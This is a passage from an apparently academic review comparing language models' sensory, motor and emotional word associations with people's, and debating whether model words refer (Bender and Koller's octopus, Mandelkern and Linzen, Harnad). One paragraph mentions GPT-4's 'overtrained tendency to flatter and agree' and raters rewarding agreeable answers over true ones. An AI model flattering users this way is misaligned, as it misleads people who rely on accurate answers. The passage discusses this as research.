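Models' weaknesses don't follow the same order. I divided GPT-4's correlation with people on each sense, from Lee and colleagues' data, by the estimated human ceiling. GPT-4 reaches about three quarters of the ceiling for taste, four fifths for smell, hearing, touch and interoception, and slightly more for sight. If a shortage of words were the main problem, GPT-4 should do much worse on smell than on hearing, but it does about equally well on both.

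The case is stronger for movement. Hicke and colleagues tested five small language models with *probes*, simple statistical models trained to predict a story's scores from a language model's internal vectors. For most of the senses and body parts, the probes accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation between stories, but for the torso they never accounted for more than 17%. The order of the twelve scores from easiest to hardest to predict was almost identical in all five models, which suggests that the limit comes from the text or the ratings rather than the design of any one model. The ratings may be part of the problem, since Mandarin speakers rated the torso much less consistently than sight.

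The Lancaster norms have no separate question about balance or muscular effort, so studies that rely on them leave out the sensations for which this explanation is most plausible.

### How developers train models to talk

A model could contain plenty of information about bodies but seldom use it because its later training discourages talking about them. If so, models should recognise sensory language well but write it differently from people, and models from different companies might depart from human usage in different ways.

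Hicke and colleagues found both. They took 1,000 prompts from the same Reddit forum and had 18 instruction-tuned models from six families write a story for each, then added GPT-3.5 stories from an earlier collection. In one prompt, God meets everyone in disguise, as a teacher or a mailman, to test their morality, and only the narrator has worked this out. Microsoft's Phi 4 began its story with a narrator who had always noticed peculiarities in everyday life. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash began with "The chipped ceramic mug warmed my hands" and then described the rain on the window.

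All 19 models differed reliably from people on at least ten of the twelve scores. The Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scores, while the Llama, Phi, Qwen and OLMo models used less on nearly all of them. OpenAI's models fell in between. The method ignores context, so "bitter" counts as a taste word even in "a bitter dispute". The differences were small compared with the average scores, but a simple classifier using only the twelve scores could tell people's stories from a model's much better than chance.

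None of these models has ever held a warm mug, so missing experience alone does not easily explain why one family of models writes about warm mugs more than people do and another writes about them less.

Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause in 44,848 pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic had published, with the preferred reply in each pair marked. Developers use such preferences in instruction tuning, and Microsoft has said it used this collection for Phi 4. The rejected replies contained more language about sight, touch, smell, hands and several other body parts, though the biggest gap, for sight, was only 0.04. For the Llama and Phi models, the kinds of sensory language most common in rejected replies also tended to be the kinds the models underused most, with correlations of up to 0.92 across the twelve scores.

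These correlations are probably weaker evidence than they look. Sight and concreteness have the highest scores, so anything that made a model's writing more or less vivid would show up most there. That might be why three of the four Gemini models also have strong correlations, but in the opposite direction. A better test would have a base model and its instruction-tuned version write the same stories, but Hicke and colleagues used only tuned models for this part.

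The same data count against this explanation for emotional words, since they give no reason to think that tuning discourages talk of feelings. The preferred replies contained more interoceptive language than the rejected ones, and one of the high-scoring sentences was about the capacity to love others. In *The Grounding Gap*, base models did mention internal states somewhat more often than their tuned versions, but relied just as heavily on verbal associations.

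On another task, instruction tuning made models more like people. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 of these questions, which covered 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects and compared it with a map based on the judgments of more than 12,000 people. Instruction tuning was one of the best predictors of a close match. Tuned models put objects of the same category closer together, as people might, but part of their advantage may be that they answer questions more reliably than base models.

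Xu and colleagues doubt that tuning affects their results, because the usual procedure penalises a model for moving too far from its original probabilities. This argument is reasonable for ratings but less convincing for free association, where a small change in probabilities can change which word comes first.

### Faults in the comparison

Some of the difference may come from how researchers compare people and models. If so, the difference should shrink when they change the question, the scale or the statistics.

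Rating scales are one source of trouble. Here are average ratings of the word "teatime" from Lee and colleagues' study, on the Lancaster scale from 0 to 5:

| | Hearing | Taste | Touch | Interoception | Smell | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o rated teatime far higher than people did for taste, smell and touch. The cosine similarity between the two sets of ratings is still 0.97, because cosine compares proportions, and the model and the people gave roughly similar proportions to the six senses. The gap is large when measured by the size of the ratings. GPT-4o gave high ratings in general (its average for touch was 2.3, against 1.2 for people), so some of its disagreement with people is about how to use the scale rather than what teatime is like.

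Ratings also depend on the question asked. Xu and colleagues compared the models with a second set of published norms, for scales on which the models had already done well. These norms contain no question about actions of the hand or arm, so the researchers used one about grasping. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for grasping, but only 0.66 for the hand or arm. Part of the weakness on movement may therefore come from the Lancaster questions, which are harder to interpret than a question about whether you can pick something up.

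The published norms could also make models seem more like people than they are. The Glasgow and Lancaster norms have been public for years, so later models may well have been trained on text that includes them. A model that had memorized the ratings would agree with people without having learned the associations behind them. Such contamination can only make the measured differences smaller, so the true differences may be larger than the reported ones.

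Several results suggest that published ratings in the training data have only a limited effect on how well models match people. Models match the Lancaster norms less well than the Glasgow Norms, although both are public. GPT-4o-mini matched people's sensorimotor ratings at only 0.19 before Wu and colleagues trained it on some of them, and a model that had stored the ratings in a usable form should have done far better. Marjieh and colleagues' models predicted pitch judgments that nobody had published.

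Memorization of the Glasgow Norms is harder to rule out for emotional scales. On the second set of norms, GPT-4's correlation with people's arousal ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.43, and Gemini's fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Memorization could explain these drops. But the two groups of people also agreed only moderately about arousal (0.62), so the two sets of questions may have measured slightly different things. Researchers could settle the question by collecting new ratings after a model's training has ended.

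Unfair comparisons clearly explain some findings, such as the low variety of one model's answers compared with a hundred people's. They don't explain why models leave feelings out of their property lists, since that result persisted with two sets of norms, different instructions and longer lists.

### What added senses change

If the lack of senses itself causes the difference, a model that also learns from images should match people's associations better on how things look. Training on sound should help with associations about hearing, and training on a robot's movements should help with those about actions.

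Language models can learn much of how people relate objects to one another from text alone. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgments of similarity among 1,854 objects from text-only and multimodal models. Both kinds of model organised the objects along 66 interpretable dimensions, in a way that was similar but not identical to people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's vectors to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The vectors predicted people's choices less well than people agreed with one another (about 68%, where guessing gives 33%), and they diverged from people on visual dimensions. However, the people had looked at pictures, while the model had only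 words.

Direct comparisons have given conflicting results on whether training on images helps. In Studdiford and colleagues' 77 models, it had little influence on how human-like the map of objects was. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared small models built on the same text-only model, BERT. They used 320 nouns from Fernandino and colleagues' brain study and measured how well each model's similarities between nouns matched people's 48 ratings of experience and their brain activity.

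| Model | Further training | Match with experience ratings | Match with brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | sentences | 0.52 | lower than BERT |
| MCSE | sentences, and images with captions | 0.45 | lower than SimCSE |
| CLAP | sounds with captions | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The model that learned from images matched people's experience less well than the one that learned only from sentences, and the model that learned from sounds barely matched it. Restricting the test to more concrete words narrowed the gap between the text and image models but did not close it.

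This doesn't show that hearing makes a system's concepts worse. The extra training teaches a model to give a caption and its matching image or sound similar vectors. This training uses whole sentences and may weaken what BERT had learned about single words. Even SimCSE, which was trained without images or sounds, did slightly worse than BERT. The amounts of training data also differed, and all of these models are small by current standards.

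By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that training on images does help models match brain activity for concepts. It also notes a problem with some earlier studies whose results favoured such models. If people see pictures in the scanner and only one of the models receives pictures too, that model may score higher because it has more information about the test, not because it represents concepts in a more human way.

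There is little evidence that processing sound brings a model's ratings closer to people's. GPT-4o can process sound and GPT-4 can't, but GPT-4o's ratings for hearing were no closer to people's than GPT-4's were. Its ratings were closer for interoception, a sense that neither model has.

### Why pictures may add so little

Models learn to connect words and pictures from captions that people write, so reporting bias affects what they learn from images too. Someone who photographs a crowd at a stadium will probably write "at the game today!" and not say how many people are there. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, describe where one thing is in relation to another. The single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions.

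They then tested models on position, counting, negation and the order of events. Open models scored 54 percentage points below people on average, and making the models or the collections larger did not solve the problem. Translating captions from other languages into English didn't help either, so the omissions aren't unique to English speakers.

The same models handle the colour of bananas well, even though captions are also unlikely to mention it. Kamath and colleagues explain that black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. A scene before a game, by contrast, looks nothing like a scene before an exam. Images therefore help most with qualities that look alike wherever they occur, which are also the qualities people find easiest to describe in text.

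Kamath and colleagues got two to three times as many mentions of number and position in captions of the same pictures by giving instructions that drew out detail. Training on such captions improved the models.

A text-only model may also have learned more about appearances than it normally uses. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, compared text-only versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with a vision model that had learned only from images. They gave the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images to the language model and the images themselves to the vision model. For each caption they found the *k* captions with the most similar vectors, did the same for the images, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared:

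alignment = average of (shared neighbours / k)

If three of a caption's ten nearest neighbours are also among its image's ten nearest neighbours, that caption scores 0.3.

One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. When the model just continued the caption, it wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When Wang and colleagues told the model to imagine seeing what the caption describes, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods. Across the whole set, telling the model to see brought it closer to the vision model, and telling it to hear brought it closer to a model trained on sounds.

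The effect appeared only when the model wrote a continuation. When the researchers took the model's vectors straight after the caption, the instruction made the match worse. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also worsened the match, so the model had to produce details that suited the scene. Larger models gained more. On yes-or-no questions about pictures that the model knew only from captions, the instruction raised accuracy slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

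Wang and colleagues' result shows that one verb in an instruction can bring out information about appearances that the model would otherwise not use. It doesn't show that the instruction makes associations more human, because they measured similarity to another model, not to people.

None of these studies includes a model trained on a robot's movements, although the gap is clearest for movement. Xu and colleagues point to RT-2, a model that connects images and language with a robot's actions, as a step in this direction. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, give only one of them the robot data, and compare both copies' answers about words such as "shrug" and "kick" with newly collected human answers.

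### Matching explanations to findings

Ratings and free answers seem to need different explanations. For ratings of movement, the most plausible cause of the gap between models and people is that text contains too little information about movement, though badly chosen questions make the gap look larger. Giving a model a body would be one way to supply that information, but training on people's ratings of other words closed much of the gap without any new experience, so the models must already have had some of it.

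Missing information doesn't explain well why models leave feelings out of lists of properties, since they can usually supply those feelings when asked. Base models already give many verbal associations, so models probably pick up this habit from predicting text, before instruction tuning. Writing about a word itself, such as "redundancy", tends to define it by other words, and a model may be continuing that kind of writing. People could still differ from models because they have lived through what the words describe, which makes some things come to mind sooner. No experiment so far has distinguished this effect of experience from a difference in how people and models habitually answer.

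| Explanation | Physical words | Colour | Emotional and abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People leave the obvious unsaid | Can explain weak ratings for everyday movements, but not the gains from training on other words' ratings | Can explain why small models say bananas are green, but not why large ones say yellow | Can explain little, because models rate the feelings well that they leave out of their lists |
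| Some experience is hard to put into words | Can explain trouble with timbre and the torso, but not why smell is no worse than hearing | Can explain little, because people describe colour easily | Might explain missing bodily sensations, but not missing common words such as "joy" |
| Instruction tuning discourages talk of bodies | Can explain replies such as "I have no body" and some differences between companies, but not why one model does well on concreteness and badly on touch | Can explain why models seldom justify a colour by a feeling, but not the errors of untuned models | Can explain a small part of the missing feelings, but base models also give many verbal associations |
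| The comparison is unfair | Can explain part of the gap through scales and questions, and contamination may hide some of it | Can explain some of the difference over "gricker", where people's choices were spread out and GPT-3.5's were not | Can explain some of the gap through the sorting of answers, but the gap appears with two sets of norms |
| The missing senses matter in themselves | Can explain the weakness on movement, but not why sound training failed to improve ratings for hearing | Can explain why painters answer differently, but not how text-only models learned which colours are alike | Might explain the missing feelings, but not why models list things to see, hear and do as often as people |

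## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A Parisian who hears "Paris" might think of rent, and a tourist might think of the Eiffel Tower, but they both use the word for the same city. People can also have the same associations with a name and use it for different things. Two villages may each have a baker called Anna whom everyone associates with bread and early mornings, but the name refers to a different woman in each.

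*Reference* is the relation between a word like "Paris" and the city it names. Two people can use a word to refer to the same thing but have different associations with it, or the reverse, so experiments on association don't settle whether a model's words refer to anything. When a chatbot writes "Paris", the word may refer to the city or may only appear to.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), give the best-known argument that models cannot learn what words mean. They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, above all the speaker's *communicative intent* (what the speaker wants to get across). Someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind, and a listener understands by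 working out that intent from the words.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so he writes "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Finally a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only a couple of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

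Without the octopus, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone contains too little information for anyone to learn that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will eventually fail at some request that a person could handle.

Most chatbots no longer learn only from form, because developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accept that other data, such as images paired with text, could teach a system some meaning. Strictly, their argument covers only base models trained on text alone.

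The definition of meaning is also disputed. In a 2022 paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts, and that a model's internal states can have such roles. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and that meaning seems to come from the phrase's relations to "energy", "engine" and "impossible". But this view doesn't show that a model's words refer to anything. "Anna" has the same role in both villages, so its relations to "bread" and "early" don't determine which woman it names.

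The argument depends most on the claim that form contains too little information. Bender and Koller ask us to imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and must then run one. They also imagine a model that learns from English text and from photographs not matched to the text, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, and say they made them so deliberately, because the training leaves out exactly what the tests require.

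A learner might still have some chance in both cases. Code on GitHub includes tests in which programmers write down what a program should produce. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had taught it to recognise them, but they don't explain why a system that is good at finding patterns couldn't learn to recognise them by itself. In the case of the photographs, Wang, Isola and Cheung found, using captions and images, that a text-only model and a vision model place some of the same things near one another. A learner might therefore match parts of the two arrangements without any labels.

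*Understanding AI* (2024) answers the octopus argument more generally. It argues that models understand language in an elementary sense because large bodies of text "somehow mirror the world." But a map of place names built from word vectors would fit a second planet with the same layout equally well, so mirroring alone doesn't explain why the names refer to places on this one.

### The failed prediction

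Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2, a base model from 2019. One reply was that A should "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They thought no pure language model could do such sums.

Later models do such sums easily and give sensible advice about coconut catapults and bears. Bender and Koller could not reply that the octopus had heard too little, because they held that the amount of form makes no difference. They also thought that a learner without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, which overlooks models' ability to generalise.

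Today's chatbots have also learned from ratings and images, so this isn't a conclusive refutation. But ratings and images probably taught them little about making weapons from sticks, so most of what they know about it must come from text.

A defender could say instead that advice about bears never required meaning. Bender and Koller argue similarly that if systems that had never seen paired translations came to translate as well as those that had, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding. The same reply can be given to any success, but each use leaves fewer tasks that count as requiring meaning, until the prediction that the octopus will fail has no content. The defender is then left with Searle's position that good answers are never enough to show understanding.

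### What a learner can provably recover

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, treated the dispute about tests in code mathematically. A programmer can write a line asserting that x equals 3, which stops the program if x has any other value. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so these lines indicate which expressions have the same value. Similarly, if people mostly say what is true, the sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that both descriptions refer to the same cat.

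Merrill and colleagues give the learner the best possible conditions. It may ask any finite number of questions of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?", and a perfect helper answers. The learner must then give each expression a code. A second procedure, which sees only the codes and the context, has to decide whether two expressions have the same value there. If μ(e) is the code for expression e, the learner succeeds when

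the procedure answers "same" for μ(e) and μ(e′) in a context ⇔ e and e′ have the same value in that context

for all expressions and all contexts in which both are valid.

The learner can always succeed if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. For example, "2+6" equals 8 whatever text surrounds it. The learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, asking whether each one equals the expression. The position of the first match becomes the expression's code. "2+6" and "4+4" both match "8" first, so they get the same code, and "2+7" gets a different one. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

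Without transparency, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues construct small programs that check whether a number n is less than M and print the result. Each program states n, but M is a fixed number that no program reveals. The learner has to work out when the result is the same as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and is told "same" each time. If M is infinite, the answer will always be "same". But if M is 1,001, the learner would have received the same three answers, even though the result is false from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner can ask only finitely many questions, so if every answer is "same", it can't tell whether M is infinite or one higher than the largest n it asked about.

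This impossibility depends on two strong assumptions, that n has no upper limit and that the learner must never make a mistake. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, about twenty questions are enough. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder, because what "that" stands for may depend on the surroundings as well as the text.

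Experiments with real models suggest the same thing. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language learned to evaluate and compare them consistently. They did much worse when the researchers removed only the transparency.

Even the positive result doesn't show that a learner can work out what expressions refer to. The learner finds out that "2+6" and "8" have the same value, but not what the value is, just as it could find out that two descriptions fit one cat without knowing which cat. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding can't understand meaning if understanding requires identifying objects in the world. Their theorems concern recovering relations among expressions, which are closer to what Piantadosi and Hill mean by meaning.

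### Reference through other speakers

Bender and Koller ask whether a model could learn which things words refer to, but a speaker's words may refer to things even if the speaker hasn't learned this. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with an example in which ants' tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

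Suppose Luke learned everything he knows about Peano from one mistaken sentence. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. If he repeats the claim in a message, the message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that when Luke writes "Peano", the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to that man, whatever Luke believes or has experienced. They take this view, called *externalism*, from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

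Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about "water" and presumably had the same associations with it. Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm," because they defer to people who can tell the difference.

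On this view, models never receive form alone. The name "Peano" in their training text already has a history that leads back to Peano, and that history matters for reference whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer.

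One reason to doubt that a language model's words refer to anything is that the model may lack the right intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that critics often conflate this objection with the one about grounding. Mandelkern and Linzen think that reference requires at most an intention to use a word as one's community does, which a small child has without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether models have this intention. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, so it could be indeterminate what some of its words refer to, as sometimes happens with people.

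They close by imagining Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

The example is less helpful than it seems, because Izzy is a person. Readers will assume he has wishes and intentions, and they may accept that his words refer to something for that reason. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model has anything similar.

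A word can also refer to something even if whatever produced it doesn't refer to anything. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a word that refers to Peano, although the photocopier refers to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the reference of words from that of speakers, and they argue only about words. Unlike a photocopier, a model produces new sentences, but their argument alone doesn't show that the model itself refers to anything.

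### Internal states that track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a model's internal states can themselves be about things. For this, a state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have kept the state because that information helped it succeed. The second condition gives the state a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive.

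A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, because facts such as Canberra being the capital of Australia shape what people write, and that text shapes the model. Their main argument that a model can meet the second condition concerns the further training that makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. If an internal state helps the model to answer "Canberra" and not "Sydney", it persists through this training because it carries information about Australia. It then has the function of tracking a fact, and can fail at it, as a heart can fail to pump. The possibility of failure matters because an account of reference has to explain how a state can be wrong about something and still be about it.

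Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on text prediction alone. This training rewards matching what people write, which isn't always true. In a board game, however, the legal next move depends on where the pieces are, so predicting moves rewards tracking the board. They report that models trained on game moves encode the board position, and that this encoding influences the moves the models produce.

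Their emphasis has changed a little since the first version. The 2023 abstract relied particularly on models trained with human feedback, but the 2026 abstract doesn't mention feedback and bases the case on the two conditions in general. In their own summary of the published paper, training for accuracy is still the most straightforward argument.

They have kept the claim that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. A model that receives pictures may track only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training rewarded tracking the objects in them. Connecting a chatbot to a robot arm so that it turns spoken commands into movements doesn't change what its existing states are about. Systems such as Gemini Robotics are a more interesting case. Some of their internal states persist because they help the robot's actions succeed.

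One weakness of this argument is that human raters reward answers they like, which aren't always true. Before a published conversation with GPT-4, Harnad had to ask it to suppress what *Language Writ Large* calls its "overtrained tendency to flatter and agree". If a state in the model persisted because it pleased raters, its function would be to track what they like. The argument therefore works better where developers check answers against facts than where they reward agreeable ones.

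If Schüle is right that this training leaves a model's representations largely unchanged, the case for reference may still hold, because training can preserve a useful state it did not create. But a state that survives only because the training never affected it hasn't been selected for anything.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree, because they don't claim that models understand. Their conditions are easy to meet, though. A thermometer's maker kept the design that tracks temperature, so its reading is plausibly about temperature too. They also allow that a model's states may divide up the world in unfamiliar ways, so the state behind "dog" might track something that only partly overlaps with dogs.

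### The case that models only borrow

Harnad thinks this account misses the problem. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a point-by-point reply, he defines grounding as a capacity, so "apple" is grounded for you if you can recognise apples and do things with them. Not every word needs to be grounded this way. He and colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others, but a text-only model has none.

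One objection is that people born blind learn about colour from other people's words, much as a model does. Harnad replies that blind people connect what they hear with their own experience of other things, so their colour words depend on other words that are grounded in experience.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad accepts that language models pass the text-only Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a machine's messages from a person's. But he thinks they cheat by using a "superhuman database of crib notes" written by grounded people. He would require the robotic version of the test, in which the machine must also handle things as well as a person can. He says a model can still teach people new words, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in the definition. Someone who knows horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a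 chatbot.

Harnad's view also suggests a reply to the story of Luke. Luke needs no experience of Peano to refer to him, but he has plenty of experience of other people, and of books and phones. Even if no single word needs a link to experience, a speaker may still need some such links to refer to things. The example of Izzy is meant to show that a speaker can refer without any, so the strength of this reply depends largely on whether you trust your first reaction to him.

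The weak point in Harnad's position is his requirement that each speaker have some grounded words of their own. Someone who can't recognise an elm can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because other people in the community can recognise them. Harnad would say that this speaker at least understands "tree" and "leaf" directly. But that describes how people acquire words, and he still needs an argument that a system which relies on the community for all its words can't refer.

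*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, a person consults sources and interprets them, which gives a set of statements, P_human. On the other route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives a second set, P_AI. The model's answer is sound if

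P_AI ⊆ P_human

so that it contains nothing a well-informed person couldn't have drawn from reliable sources. Anything extra is a *hallucination*, even if it happens to be true. A false statement that is already in the human set doesn't count as one.

The model's answers are measured against human sources rather than against the world, which only people experience directly. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. Harnad agrees that models lack grounding but thinks "circumvent" is too generous.

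The framework describes borrowing clearly, but it can't show that models do nothing more than borrow. It defines the step from a model's output to its meaning as the user's interpretation, so the user supplies the meaning by definition. It also deliberately leaves out the statistical workings of models, where Coelho Mollo and Millière look for states that track the world.

### Reference as a profile

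Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that both sides tend to picture reference too simply, as a line from a word to a thing. We can't look into other people's minds to check what "Paris" is attached to, so we judge that they mean Paris because they can answer questions about it, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee therefore describes reference as a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together pick out one thing.

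A model's profiles don't include memories and perceptions as people's do, but Rhee argues that a model can still have a derivative form of reference. Events shape what people do, which shapes how they write, and training turns the relations in their writing into numbers that affect the model's output. Researchers have found internal features that correspond to particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and Rhee counts these as indirect evidence.

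This is a useful addition to the chain-of-use view, which explains why "Paris" is connected to a city but not how a model talks about the right Paris in a given sentence. It also makes associations relevant to reference again. If feelings and memories are part of a profile, then a model that leaves feelings out of its answers has a different profile from a person's. But a Parisian and a tourist also have different profiles, and they mean the same city. Rhee would have to say which parts of a profile determine what a word refers to. The differences between people's and models' associations could easily lie in the other parts.

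### Where the sides disagree

The opponents in this debate mostly agree about what chatbots can do and how they came to do it, but they judge the same cases differently because they disagree about what a system must have for its words or states to be about something.

| What reference requires | Model trained only to predict text | Chatbot trained to give accurate answers | Robot that learned by handling things |
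|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of use back to the thing (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes, if it belongs to the speech community | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| A state with the function of tracking the thing (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Perhaps, in areas such as board games | Yes | Yes, for what its training rewarded it for tracking |
| The ability to recognise and handle enough things (Harnad) | No | No | Possibly, if its abilities matched a person's |

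A better chatbot would not change any of these verdicts. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the relevant evidence is which of the model's internal states persist through training, and why. For Harnad, it would be a robot that learned what apples are by picking them up. Mandelkern and Linzen need a clearer account of what it takes to join a speech community, which measurements of a model can't provide on their own.

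The three conclusions also conflict less than they appear to, because one is about words, one is about internal states, and one is about what a whole system can do. The word "apple" in a chatbot's reply could refer to apples because of how people have used the word, and a state inside the chatbot could have the function of tracking facts about apples, even if the chatbot could not pick an apple out of a bowl.

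## Does the difference show a lack of understanding?

Suppose you mention grief to someone and they can offer only "sorrow", "mourning" and "bereavement". You might wonder how much they know about grief beyond its dictionary entry. Language models often answer in this way, and it is tempting to conclude that they don't understand the word. The argument would run as follows:

1. Models' associations with words for physical and emotional things differ systematically from people's.
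2. They differ because models lack the experiences that people have had.
3. Understanding such a word requires associations shaped by those experiences.
4. So models do not understand these words.

The evidence supports, with qualifications, the claim that models and people associate words differently. Models rate the pleasantness of words much as people do, and the clearest gaps are in ratings of movement and in what models mention unprompted. It is less certain that these gaps come from models' lack of experience, since omissions in text, answering habits and flaws in the comparison could explain much of them.

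Even if both claims were true, the conclusion might not follow. Kim and colleagues found that people born blind group animals by colour quite differently from sighted people, very probably because they can't see. Yet nobody would say that they don't understand the word "panda". They lack one piece of knowledge about pandas, but the rest of what they know is enough to understand the word. So the claim that understanding requires associations shaped by experience needs closer examination.

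### A rose, a grief and a perfect copy

Three imagined cases separate having an experience from having the usual associations.

A woman born without a sense of smell has seen and touched roses and heard all her life that they smell sweet. If you asked her what "rose" brings to mind, she might well say "scent", as other people do.

A man has great trouble identifying his own feelings, a trait called alexithymia. After his brother dies, he sleeps badly and feels a tightness in his chest, but he doesn't recognise this as grief. If asked about the word "grief", he might mention funerals and paperwork.

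Finally, a developer trains a text-only model on the published norms until it reproduces every average rating and every common association.

| Case | Has had the experience | Usual associations |
|---|---|---|
| Woman born without smell, "rose" | All of it except the scent | Probably |
| Man who has trouble identifying his feelings, "grief" | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Model that copied the norms, any word | No | Yes |

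The copying model is a problem for the argument. If you think it still doesn't understand "rose", then your real objection is that it has never seen or touched a rose, which we knew without an experiment, and not that its associations differ from ours. If you think it does understand, then you accept that understanding doesn't require experience.

A defender could reply that unusual associations are a symptom, and that copying the norms might hide a lack of understanding without removing it, just as a drug can bring down a fever without curing the infection. This is a good reply, but a symptom is only informative if you know its cause, and a list of synonyms can have many causes.

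In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme copier, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use it to illustrate the worry that language models only repeat text they have memorised. They point out that language models are not such machines. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. A model can still succeed for the wrong reasons, so Millière and Buckner also distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the ability the task is meant to reveal.

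To test whether a model has only memorized the norms, we can ask it something they don't cover. A stored table could show that people strongly associate roses with smell, but not whether you would smell a rose in a garage full of petrol fumes. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some words, its ratings of other words also improved, which copying the table could not achieve.

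Experience doesn't guarantee the usual associations either. The grieving man's associations come from what happened to him, yet they are unlike most people's. He may understand the word perfectly well when he reads about a widow in a novel, but he can't recognise grief in himself.

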